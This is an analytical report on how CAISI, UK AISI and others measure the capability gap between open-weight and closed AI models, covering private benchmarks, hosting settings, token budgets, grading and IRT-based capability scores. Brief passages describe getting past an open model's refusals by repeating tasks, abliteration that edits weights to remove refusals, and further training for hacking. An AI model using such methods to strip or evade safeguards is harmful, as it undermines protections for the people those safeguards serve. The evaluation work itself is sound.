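The larger private share can't be the whole explanation, so the new tests must have changed the gap in other ways too. Suppose the same two models produced both gaps and only the private share changed, from 40% to 60%. For the gap to grow from 3 points to 12, the open model would have to trail by an average of 30 points on the private tests and lead by an average of 15 on the public ones. K3.1 Pro did lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%, but its 31-point deficit on HLE-Diamond makes such a large average lead on public tests very unlikely.

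The tests in version 5 were probably harder for open models for reasons unrelated to secrecy, since that version gave much more weight to agent work. Artificial Analysis (2026) made a similar change in June and said then that harder and more realistic agent tasks "better separate frontier models". Because the company changed secrecy, difficulty and subject together, the jump from 3 points to 12 does not show how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of secrecy, Artificial Analysis would have to test the same models on public and private tasks of the same type and difficulty.

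The gap had also been wide after an earlier overhaul. When Artificial Analysis launched version 4 in January, it replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 then led with 51, and GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model, scored 42, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen from 9 points to 6 by the end of April. Developers of open models may have learned how to raise their scores on the new tests, or their models may simply have improved. Either would narrow the gap, so a narrowing gap on a fixed set of tests is weaker evidence that open models are catching up than it looks.

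### Tests that outsiders cannot repeat

Private tests protect against contamination, but readers have to trust whoever runs them. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary cited its first DeepSeek evaluation as evidence of American dominance. The department therefore has an interest in the result, and it controls the only copy of PortBench. Outsiders cannot check the test for mistakes or for a choice of programs that favors American models.

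Florian Brand makes a related criticism in the part of the newsletter he mainly wrote. Brand and Lambert attribute V4 Pro's large deficit in CAISI's capability score to three benchmarks and find a problem with each: CAISI extrapolated the CTF-Archive-Diamond result from a subset, kept PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Lambert also considers the benchmarks imperfect, but believes closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

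The objection to ARC-AGI-2 seems minor. The reader who asked about V4 Pro's lag gave the official scores as 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, compared with CAISI's 79% and 63%. Both scores are about 6 points lower under CAISI's method, and the gap between them is still about 16 points. The ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, controls the puzzles, so it could check a result for V4 Pro. The extrapolated CTF-Archive-Diamond score is a more serious weakness, but outsiders can at least test V4 Pro on public hacking challenges.

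PortBench is therefore the only one of the three that nobody outside CAISI can test. It shares software engineering, one of five equally weighted domains, with at least one other benchmark, so it accounts for at most a tenth of the overall result. Even serious flaws in PortBench would not by themselves explain an eight-month lag.

CAISI answers the charge of bias by saying that it committed to its full suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did unexpectedly well. But it could still have favoured one side when it chose the suite. It had already tested three DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking and knew they were weak at hacking tasks, so it could have predicted that a harder hacking benchmark would produce a large gap. It also had a good reason to want a harder benchmark, because cybersecurity is central to its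 mandate and GPT-5 had already solved nearly three-quarters of the older Cybench tasks. CAISI's report does not date the commitment or cite a public record of it.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 makes a deliberate distortion of CAISI's cyber results less likely. UK AISI, whose remit does not include ranking countries, endorsed the finding that K3 was well behind the leading American models on cyber tasks. One of the two tests was the public ExploitBench, which outsiders can run themselves. However, the assessment covered only cyber and included neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2, so it does not show whether the May suite was a fair sample of what AI models do.

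Some political conclusions do not depend on CAISI's private tests. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that DeepSeek V4 shows the American lead is holding and that export controls are working. He cites DeepSeek's own technical paper, in which the company concedes that it trails the frontier. A reader who distrusts CAISI can therefore accept that DeepSeek is behind but dispute how far.

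In May, CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench and, "in the near future", a fuller account of its scoring method. With a good description, outsiders could judge whether the programs are varied, whether the hidden test cases accept every correct solution, and whether the partial credit is sensible, but they could not verify that V4 Pro scored 44%.

A tester can disclose much of its method without giving away the tasks. Artificial Analysis keeps the AA-Briefcase test private but has published example tasks, the agent scaffold, and the instructions given to the model and to the AI models that mark its work. Alternatively, a second tester could run the same private tasks. UK AISI could run PortBench on V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 without either government publishing any of the programs, but the K3 assessment included no exchange of that kind.

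## How the models are run during the test

Two testers using the same private tasks could still get different scores, because each decides how to run the models. Testers have to make more of these decisions for an open-weight model than for a closed one. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services that already run them, but for V4 Pro it had to load the weights onto its own machines and choose the settings. A mistake in either step can lower a capable model's score.

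### Hosting, precision and settings

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with H200 and B200 chips, Nvidia processors built for AI work. Whoever hosts a model chooses how precisely to store its parameters. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory needed, but the rounding can reduce accuracy. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It then reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to verify that the rounding had little effect on accuracy. Its May evaluation does not state the precision it used for V4 Pro.

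A model writes one token at a time, and its sampling settings control how it picks each token from a list of candidates. Temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and top_p removes the least likely candidates from the list. Poor values can make a model ramble or repeat itself. A limit on answer length can cut off the reasoning before the model reaches an answer. An agent may also lose track of its plan if the host discards its reasoning between steps. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended values for all these settings.

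CAISI compared V4 Pro's GPQA-Diamond score with the one DeepSeek reported, which would probably have exposed a badly faulty installation. But GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the comparison would not reveal a fault in how the model calls tools or handles a long history. Such a fault would lower V4 Pro's scores on PortBench and the hacking puzzles, where its gaps were largest. The comparison could also miss a small loss, because CAISI's July table gives V4 Pro's GPQA-Diamond score a margin of 2.1 points.

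CAISI warns that tests run through services hosted by DeepSeek, Z.ai or another company may give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It did not query those services, so it has no estimate of the difference. UK AISI used outside providers for its open-weight models, but it doesn't name them, state the precision at which the models ran or report a check like CAISI's.

Two models can run in nominally the same scaffold and get different help from it, depending on how they are hosted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, used OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services for their models. For the others it used OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosting companies, with one main provider and two in reserve. The testing software relied on the leading developers' services to store repeated input and shorten long histories, and used a generic shortening method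 where a service offered none.

### Weighted tokens and total tokens

For agent tasks, CAISI put every model in Inspect's ReAct scaffold and allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. The May evaluation refers readers to an appendix of the 2025 DeepSeek report for the definition. The July assessment, which used the same budgets, gives it as a sum:

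weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input is text the model reads for the first time. Total input counts the agent's whole history again each time the scaffold resends it to the model. Repeated input gets little weight, much as developers charge little for it.

UK AISI limits total tokens instead, so its budgets look much larger than CAISI's. The next table compares them by showing how many steps a hypothetical agent could take under each budget if it wrote 500 tokens per step and its history grew by 2,000 tokens per step. It assumes that nothing shortens the history and that UK AISI's limits include repeated input.

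| Limit | Where the testers used it | Steps the agent could take |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million total tokens | UK AISI, 70 narrow tasks | 49 |
| 500,000 weighted tokens | CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | 135 |
| 1 million weighted tokens | CAISI, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 200 |
| 50 million total tokens | UK AISI, full set of 96 narrow tasks | 222 |
| 100 million total tokens | UK AISI, "The Last Ones" | 315 |

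This agent would get four times as far with CAISI's 1 million weighted tokens as with UK AISI's 2.5 million total tokens, and nearly as far as with 50 million total tokens. The ratio would change for a model that reasons at length, because output tokens count in full towards CAISI's limit.

The July study's costs show that UK AISI counts repeated input, which hosts usually store in a cache, towards its token limit. UK AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run with V4 Pro cost $1.19. At the price CAISI listed in May, 100 million tokens of new input alone would have cost $174, so nearly all of the run's tokens must have been cached input. UK AISI's documents do not state outright that cached tokens count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes token budgets as covering all input, output and reasoning, without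 mentioning cached tokens.

### Why CAISI's SWE-bench Verified scores are low

The system prompt, scaffold and token budget could each explain part of CAISI's shortfall on SWE-bench Verified. A prompt written for the benchmark can include an instruction to reproduce the bug before trying to fix it. A tailored scaffold can provide editing tools that prevent common mistakes, whereas CAISI used a general-purpose ReAct agent. A larger token budget lets the model keep working after a failed fix.

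The budget probably matters least. The imaginary agent above would use about 18 million total tokens before reaching CAISI's limit for this benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a related test, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million total tokens added only 0.3 percentage points to the score.

CAISI ran all the models under the same conditions, so low scores don't by themselves distort the gap. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with a developer's score for another can distort it, and readers often can't tell how much the conditions differed. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 publications that report benchmark results and found that 42 stated no token budget, including OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's of Kimi K2.6.

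### What a larger budget changes

On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which UK AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token limit and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. It keeps that limit for its time-horizon estimates because models solve so many tasks without the limit that UK AISI can no longer calculate a horizon.

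A low token limit seems to reduce newer models' scores more than older models'. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million, and the difference between newer and older models grew as the limit rose. If open-weight models behave like the older closed models they match, a low limit reduces the best closed models' scores more than theirs and makes the gap in points look smaller than it is.

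This is an inference from closed models, the only kind McFadyen and colleagues tested. In UK AISI's July study, a larger budget did not change which closed models GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched, but the study does not report how the gap in points to the newest closed models changed.

Outside hacking, the effect of a larger token budget varies. McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which added an average of 12 points, although they used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger than usual added almost nothing. UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer runs eventually stopped helping.

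On "The Last Ones", no model that UK AISI tested had finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. In UK AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 had the same limit, but UK AISI and CAISI do not report whether its nine unfinished runs used all their tokens. The limit could therefore explain some of K3's deficit, particularly if K3 needs more tokens per step than the closed models.

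### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time

A tester can also give every model the same amount of money or time, and each choice favours different models. Equal tokens favour a model that achieves more per token, whatever the tokens cost. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models 100 million tokens per task, including cached input. The paper defends this method by arguing that a model can read only a limited history at each step, so total tokens grow in proportion to new ones over a long run. But the proportion can differ between agents, because one that keeps a long history uses up its budget on repeated input sooner than one that often shortens its history.

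Giving each model the same amount of money to spend favours cheap models, and open-weight models are often cheap. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 200 steps by the imaginary agent would cost about $3.70 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.60 with V4 Pro. For $3.70, V4 Pro could take about 360 steps. CAISI's weighted tokens only partly account for this. Their weights resemble GPT-5.4 mini's prices. Cached input costs 1.7% as much as output with GPT-5.4 mini, but only 0.4% as much with V4 Pro.

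The extra attempts can change a ranking. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tested a way to shorten an agent's history on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With this method, three full runs of the open-weight Kimi K2.6 cost $58, less than one run of GPT-5.3 Codex. Choosing the best of the three solutions for each task brought K2.6 level with Opus 4.7, the strongest closed model in the comparison. Without the method, three runs cost $92, more than a single run of a closed model that scored higher. The researchers were testing their own method, so the result needs independent confirmation, but it shows that a comparison at equal cost depends on the scaffold as well as the price.

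When models are given equal time, the speed of the host affects their scores. *TML-Bench* (2026) gave data-science agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes and counted any run that went over the limit as a timeout, even if the agent had produced an answer. In 20 minutes, a model can write 60,000 tokens on a host that produces 50 per second, and 180,000 on one that produces 150. Changing the host could therefore reverse the ranking of two models. Limiting tokens instead of time avoids this problem, which helps when a government agency runs one model on its own servers and reaches the other through a commercial service.

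CAISI's ExploitBench test instead limited each model to 300 messages per task. This favours a model that gets more done in each message, regardless of the message's length or price.

### Attempts and grading

UK AISI averages five attempts at each narrow task, so a model that solves a task once earns a fifth of the credit. This is a sensible measure of reliability, but an attacker may need only one success. K3 succeeded on "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. If its true success rate were 10% and each run were independent, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

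Allowing several attempts at each task might also narrow the gap. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Newer models tended to gain less on all five benchmarks in this comparison. If open-weight models again resemble older closed ones, allowing many attempts would favour them more than allowing one long one.

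This kind of scoring assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that models often cannot pick out the right answer from their own attempts. The problem is smaller in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked.

Grading can also lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to ability. GLM-5.2 scored lower without Z.ai's prompt for mathematics problems, which specifies an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, in that order. Some of the difference may come from answers that the grader could not read or match. On FrontierScience, another AI model grades the answers, so its errors also affect the score.

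Even a single agency can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. In the joint assessment two weeks later, it scored 24%. Neither document explains the change. The difference is small compared with the gap to the closed models, but it is about a third of K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2.

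### Elicitation, refusals and disabled safeguards

To find the most a model can do, a tester has to adapt the test to the model. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes changing the scaffold to give the agent its best chance on the tasks. UK AISI did not adapt its July test to the open-weight models. It thinks this lowered their scores only slightly, but it did not publish a comparison with a tuned scaffold. CAISI adapted its tests a little more, using developers' recommended settings and Z.ai's prompt.

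Refusals had little effect on the open-weight models' scores. V4 Pro sometimes declined UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. GLM-5.2 declined most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

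Refusals and filters could lower closed models' scores much more. CAISI's July tests and the joint assessment of K3 avoided most of this effect by switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards. In its May evaluation, CAISI did not state whether GPT-5.5's filters were on. If the filters were on and blocked some of the model's work on the hacking puzzles, the measured 39-point gap understates GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro.

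Because of how K3 was hosted, evaluators could run only some of the cyber tests on it, so its score is less certain and could be either too high or too low.

### Why an open-weight model has no fixed ceiling

In its July assessment, CAISI tested every model, open-weight and closed, with its refusal training in place, and did not test versions modified to stop refusing, for example by abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove refusals. Removing refusals would have added little to GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench, because the model refused nothing there.

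Further training could also add new skills. Someone with the weights can train the model on thousands of hacking tasks, rewarding each success. This can continue for years after release, with methods and data that did not exist when the government tested the model. The developer of a closed model can also improve it, but outsiders get the improved version only if the developer offers it. An open-weight model's score therefore measures the published version and is not an upper limit on what the model could do after others modify it.

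A tester can estimate that potential by doing the extra training first. In 2025, OpenAI studied the worst case for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, by training it further for dangerous biology and cyber tasks and testing the result. Such an estimate is provisional, because someone with more money, better data or a later method may get further. The training also takes skill and computing power, so most users will get results closer to the published model's score.

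The table lists the likely effect of each condition on the measured results. Where the evidence comes only from closed models, the effect on open-weight models is an inference.

| Condition | Likely bias | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI hosts the open-weight model | Lowers its score if the installation is faulty; probably little effect on V4 Pro | CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score, but that test has no agent tasks |
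| UK AISI uses outside hosts | May lower open-weight scores by an unknown amount | UK AISI reports no check of the installations |
| 8-bit precision | Lowers the open-weight score slightly, if at all | CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores with GLM-5.2 |
| One simple scaffold for all models | Lowers scores on both sides; effect on the gap unknown | CAISI's low SWE-bench Verified scores |
| Low token limit | Lowers scores on both sides; probably makes the gap in points too small | UK AISI's tests at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens |
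| Equal tokens instead of equal money | Disadvantages cheap open-weight models | *CliffCompaction*'s results for Kimi K2.6 |
| One long attempt instead of many short ones | Probably widens the gap | McFadyen and colleagues, closed models only |
| No special elicitation | Lowers open-weight scores slightly | UK AISI's own judgement |
| Refusals by open-weight models | Almost none | UK AISI got past V4 Pro's refusals by repeating tasks |
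| System-level safeguards off on closed models | Widens the gap compared with the public versions | CAISI's configuration; no published test of the size of the effect |
| Only some of the tests for K3 | Direction unknown; makes the score less certain | UK AISI and CAISI used one benchmark for its capability score |
| No further training before the test | Understates what others can make of an open-weight model | CAISI tested no modified versions; OpenAI's 2025 study shows how a tester could |

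## How task results become one capability score

After testing, CAISI has a grid of results with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a pass or fail wherever a model attempted a task. It uses item response theory (IRT) to reduce each row to a single capability score.

IRT estimates the difficulty of every task together with the ability of every model. Accounting for difficulty matters when models have taken different tests, because a model that solves 60% of an easy set may be weaker than one that solves 40% of a hard set. A plain average of tasks solved would be misleading in that case. IRT can compare two models that share few tasks, provided that other models have attempted tasks from both sets. CAISI used this method to put 35 models on one chart.

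### The formula and the scale

CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, the one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. That chance rises to 88% if its ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower.

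Evaluators can't observe θ or δ directly, so they usually look for the values that make the recorded passes and failures most likely. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high δ, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high θ.

Under this formula, a model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. The formula therefore implies that a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task, however easy or hard.

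CAISI converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by 10 and a 200-point increase multiplies them by about 3. One unit of θ is about 174 points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, which Epoch AI uses for its capability index, and sets the zero point by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of zero. CAISI does not state its own zero point, so scores from different editions of its chart may not be comparable.

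### One ability gap, several percentage gaps

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's because their scores are 460 points apart, and 10^(460/400) is about 14. The next table applies that factor to sets of equally hard tasks. The calculations from here to the end of this section are this report's own, based on CAISI's rounded figures.

| V4 Pro solves | V4 Pro's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5 should solve | Gap in points |
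|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% | 51 |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 9, 43 or 51 percentage points, depending on how hard the tasks are. The gap is largest, at 58 points, when V4 Pro solves 21% and GPT-5.5 solves 79%. Different gaps on different benchmarks therefore don't by themselves show that a model's ability varies between subjects. V4 Pro's three large gaps were all on benchmarks where it scored below 50%, and its six small gaps were on benchmarks where it scored 74% or more, so some of the difference between the large and small gaps would appear even if it trailed equally in every subject.

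The formula is much worse at predicting the sizes of the gaps. The next table shows predictions of GPT-5.5's score on each benchmark from V4 Pro's, assuming that all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard.

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, predicted | GPT-5.5, actual | Actual ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 87% | 71% | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 98% | 81% | 1.5 |
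| PortBench | 44% | 92% | 78% | 4.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 98% | 79% | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 99% | 96% | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 92% | 79% | 4.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | over 99% | 100% | no finite value |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | over 99% | 96% | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | over 99% | 99% | 4.1 |

None of the finite ratios is close to 14, but they can still be consistent with it. Ratios calculated from benchmark averages are usually too low because the tasks in a benchmark are not equally hard. Suppose V4 Pro solves 95% of the easy half of a benchmark and 5% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99.6% of the easy half and 42% of the hard half, for an average of 71%. The ratio calculated from the two averages is only 2.5, because both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and GPT-5.5's advantage on those tasks adds little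 to its average.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical work by CAISI and another NIST laboratory, estimated the difficulty of each GPQA-Diamond question from the results of 22 models. Difficulty varied widely, and the chemistry questions were particularly hard. Ho and colleagues' method accounts for this variation by giving each benchmark a slope, which is shallow when its tasks range from very easy to very hard.

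Mixed difficulty can easily explain some of the ratios. If the difficulties on CTF-Archive-Diamond follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of about 350 points would reduce a ratio of 14 to the observed 5.2. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard deviation would have to be nearly 2,000 points, almost four times the distance between the weakest and strongest models in CAISI's table. That is implausible unless the benchmark consists mostly of tasks that nearly all models solve or nearly all fail. Faulty tasks that reject correct solutions could have this effect, and the one-parameter model has no term for them. V4 Pro may also be better at SWE-bench Verified tasks, relative to GPT-5.5, than its overall score implies.

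When scores are near 100%, the ratios are too imprecise to test the formula. GPT-5.5 solved every OTIS-AIME problem, so its odds there have no upper limit. On SMT 2025, scores are rounded to whole percentages, and that alone means the true ratio could be anywhere between 2.4 and 9.4.

### How the weights work

In an unweighted fit, every task counts equally, so the 285 hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond would have more than nine times the influence of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME 2025. To avoid this, CAISI gives each domain equal weight and divides that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. If the nine published benchmarks were the only ones, CTF-Archive-Diamond would carry 20% of the total weight and OTIS-AIME 2025 about 7%. Each OTIS-AIME problem would then count about three times as much as each hacking puzzle.

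These weights make V4 Pro's deficit larger. It trails GPT-5.5 by an average of about 14 points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and by 20 points if the five domains count equally. The average gap is 39 points in cyber, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in natural sciences and 2 in mathematics. CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench together have half of the weight and account for almost nine-tenths of the 20-point gap.

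CAISI's fit used 16 benchmarks, so the actual weights differ. If the other benchmarks included the older tests that CAISI named in July, cyber and software engineering would each have had three benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench would have had weights of about 7% each, while ARC-AGI-2 would have kept its 20%. But an older test can directly affect V4 Pro's score only if V4 Pro was tested on it, and CAISI's May table lists no V4 Pro results for those tests. CAISI doesn't explain what happens to a benchmark's weight when a model has not been tested on it.

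Weighting the five domains equally is defensible because it prevents a domain from dominating the score just by having many benchmarks. But the choice of domains also affects the result. Without abstract reasoning, which has only one benchmark, the average gap would fall from 20 points to 17. Ho and colleagues identify a related problem in their own method. Because it uses one average score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight. Under CAISI's scheme, a split would leave the domain's weight unchanged but reduce the weight of the domain's other benchmarks.

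The weights affect the order of the models much less than they affect the size of the gap. When all models have taken the same tasks, a one-parameter fit ranks them by their weighted share of tasks solved. With equal domain weights, these shares are 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4 Pro, which matches the order of their capability scores. V4 Pro would draw level with Opus 4.6 only if the benchmarks for hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond), abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) and program conversion (PortBench) together carried about 4% of the total weight, with the rest spread evenly over the other six benchmarks. Giving these three skills even a modest role therefore puts V4 Pro behind.

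### One ability or several?

The formula gives each model a single ability for all tasks, from number theory to hacking, so a model with a higher score should have better odds of success on every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, which implies about three times the odds on each task. Yet V4 Pro did better on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests. Each lead is small enough to be due to chance. On OTIS-AIME 2025, for example, V4 Pro's lead of 5 points amounts to one or two problems. But given its score, Opus 4.6 should have been clearly ahead on FrontierScience, so the four results together suggest the two models have different strengths.

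Other research has found such differences between models. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and use one mainly for simplicity. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than they predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the one-parameter model to represent these differences. It places every model and every task on a two-dimensional map, and the distance between a model and a task affects the model's predicted success on that task. Two models with the same overall ability can then be predicted to do well on different groups of tasks.

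A single score still captures most of what benchmarks have in common. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed results on all 12 benchmarks of a public leaderboard for 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. One dimension accounted for 79% of the total variation in scores, and standard statistical tests did not support adding a second.

Zhu then tried to predict each of four work-related benchmarks from the other 11. Three dimensions predicted the missing scores slightly better than one with the linear methods that fitted best, but one dimension did better with methods based on decision trees. These data therefore provide modest evidence for several abilities. They cannot show differences between individual tasks, because they contain only averages for whole benchmarks.

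Zhu also found that the main dimension was closely related to release date, since newer models tend to do better on everything. After Zhu removed the effect of date, that dimension's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from about 75% to 60%. A single score may therefore be better for tracking progress from year to year than for measuring the exact gap between models released together, such as V4 Pro and a rival from the same month.

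CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 already gives a cyber result alongside the overall one. Separate scores for all five domains would be more informative for a buyer or a security official than the overall score, although each would be based on fewer tasks and have a wider margin of error.

### Are all tasks equally informative?

The one-parameter model also assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every task. A two-parameter model instead gives each task its own slope, called its discrimination. A steep slope means that slightly stronger AI models succeed at the task much more often than slightly weaker ones, while a slope of zero means that ability makes no difference.

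Tasks for language models vary widely in this respect. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one of the older benchmarks in CAISI's July score. The slopes ranged from 0 to 5, the highest value allowed, with a median of about 1.5. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148 on a question with a slope of 5 and leaves them unchanged on a question with a slope of 0. CAISI's formula uses a factor of 2.7 for both.

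*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the two-parameter model fitted better than the one-parameter model on all 53 sets of results it examined. But a two-parameter model should never fit the same data worse, because it can reproduce any one-parameter model by making all the slopes equal. Predicting results left out of the fit is a fairer test. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but it has not published the comparison.

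The choice also makes practical sense because, with 35 models, CAISI has at most 35 results from which to estimate a task's difficulty, or fewer if it averages repeated attempts, and a slope estimated from the same results would be unreliable. AI benchmarks have few models and many tasks, whereas exams for people usually have the reverse. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, using 18,000 simulated conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that traditional fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster ones could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when the models were few or clustered in ability. CAISI does not say which fitting method it used, so it is hard to judge how far these findings apply to its results.

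Adding slopes to the model would not necessarily raise V4 Pro's score. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 scored about 5 times as high as GPT-5.4 mini, another closed model, on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, but only 1.6 times as high on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times as high on FrontierScience. If the other models in the fit showed the same pattern, a two-parameter model would probably give more weight to the tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

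Some versions of IRT add a third parameter for guessing, since a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The parameter matters little for strong models. Correcting the GPQA-Diamond scores for guessing raises the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer to V4 Pro's only from 2.67 to 2.73.

### Missing results and partial credit

The natural way to fill in V4 Pro's missing results on CTF-Archive-Diamond is to estimate its ability from the tasks it attempted, use that estimate and each remaining puzzle's difficulty to calculate its chance of solving the puzzle, and average the results. This is better than reporting the raw percentage, which would be too low if the puzzles it attempted happened to be the hardest.

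The 32% estimate depends on which domains CAISI used to calculate V4 Pro's ability. Using all five would include V4 Pro's good results in mathematics and science, and would probably overestimate its hacking ability. Using only the hacking puzzles would avoid this but rely on less evidence. The reason results are missing also matters, and the Stanford AIMS Lab writes that methods for filling them in should account for it. The estimate should be sound if CAISI left puzzles out at random, but it is too high if CAISI left out the longest ones and V4 Pro is especially weak at long tasks.

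The extrapolation that Brand and Lambert criticise may not have affected the capability score, because IRT can estimate capability from the attempted puzzles alone. If CAISI used it this way, the 32% is an output of the fit and did not contribute to the 460-point gap. Even if V4 Pro's true score were 42%, the average gap across domains would fall only from 20 points to 18.

Kimi K3's cyber score needs stronger assumptions because it comes from ExploitBench alone. V4 Pro's results in May show how misleading a single test can be. Converting its odds ratio to GPT-5.5 into points would put V4 Pro 286 points behind GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but level with it on PUMaC 2024. One of those tests covers cyber and the other math, so two cyber tests would presumably disagree by less.

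CAISI's published method is for tasks that a model either solves or fails, but ExploitBench and PortBench give partial credit. K3 completed no attack, so counting only complete attacks would set no lower limit on its ability, and CAISI presumably used the partial credit in some form. UK AISI and CAISI refer readers to earlier reports for the method, but the formula in the V4 Pro evaluation does not cover partial scores, such as 32% on a task.

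### What the margins of error leave out

CAISI reports a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 28 points for both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 points plus or minus about 40, and GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are between 11 and 18 times V4 Pro's. Random variation in the results is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap.

An interval like this is usually calculated as if the formula, the weights and the choice of benchmarks were correct. Switching from domain weights to equal benchmark weights reduces the average gap in percentage points by more than a quarter, a larger relative change than the 40 points of uncertainty in the score gap. The interval also doesn't account for problems in how the test was run, such as a faulty installation or a scaffold that suits one model better.

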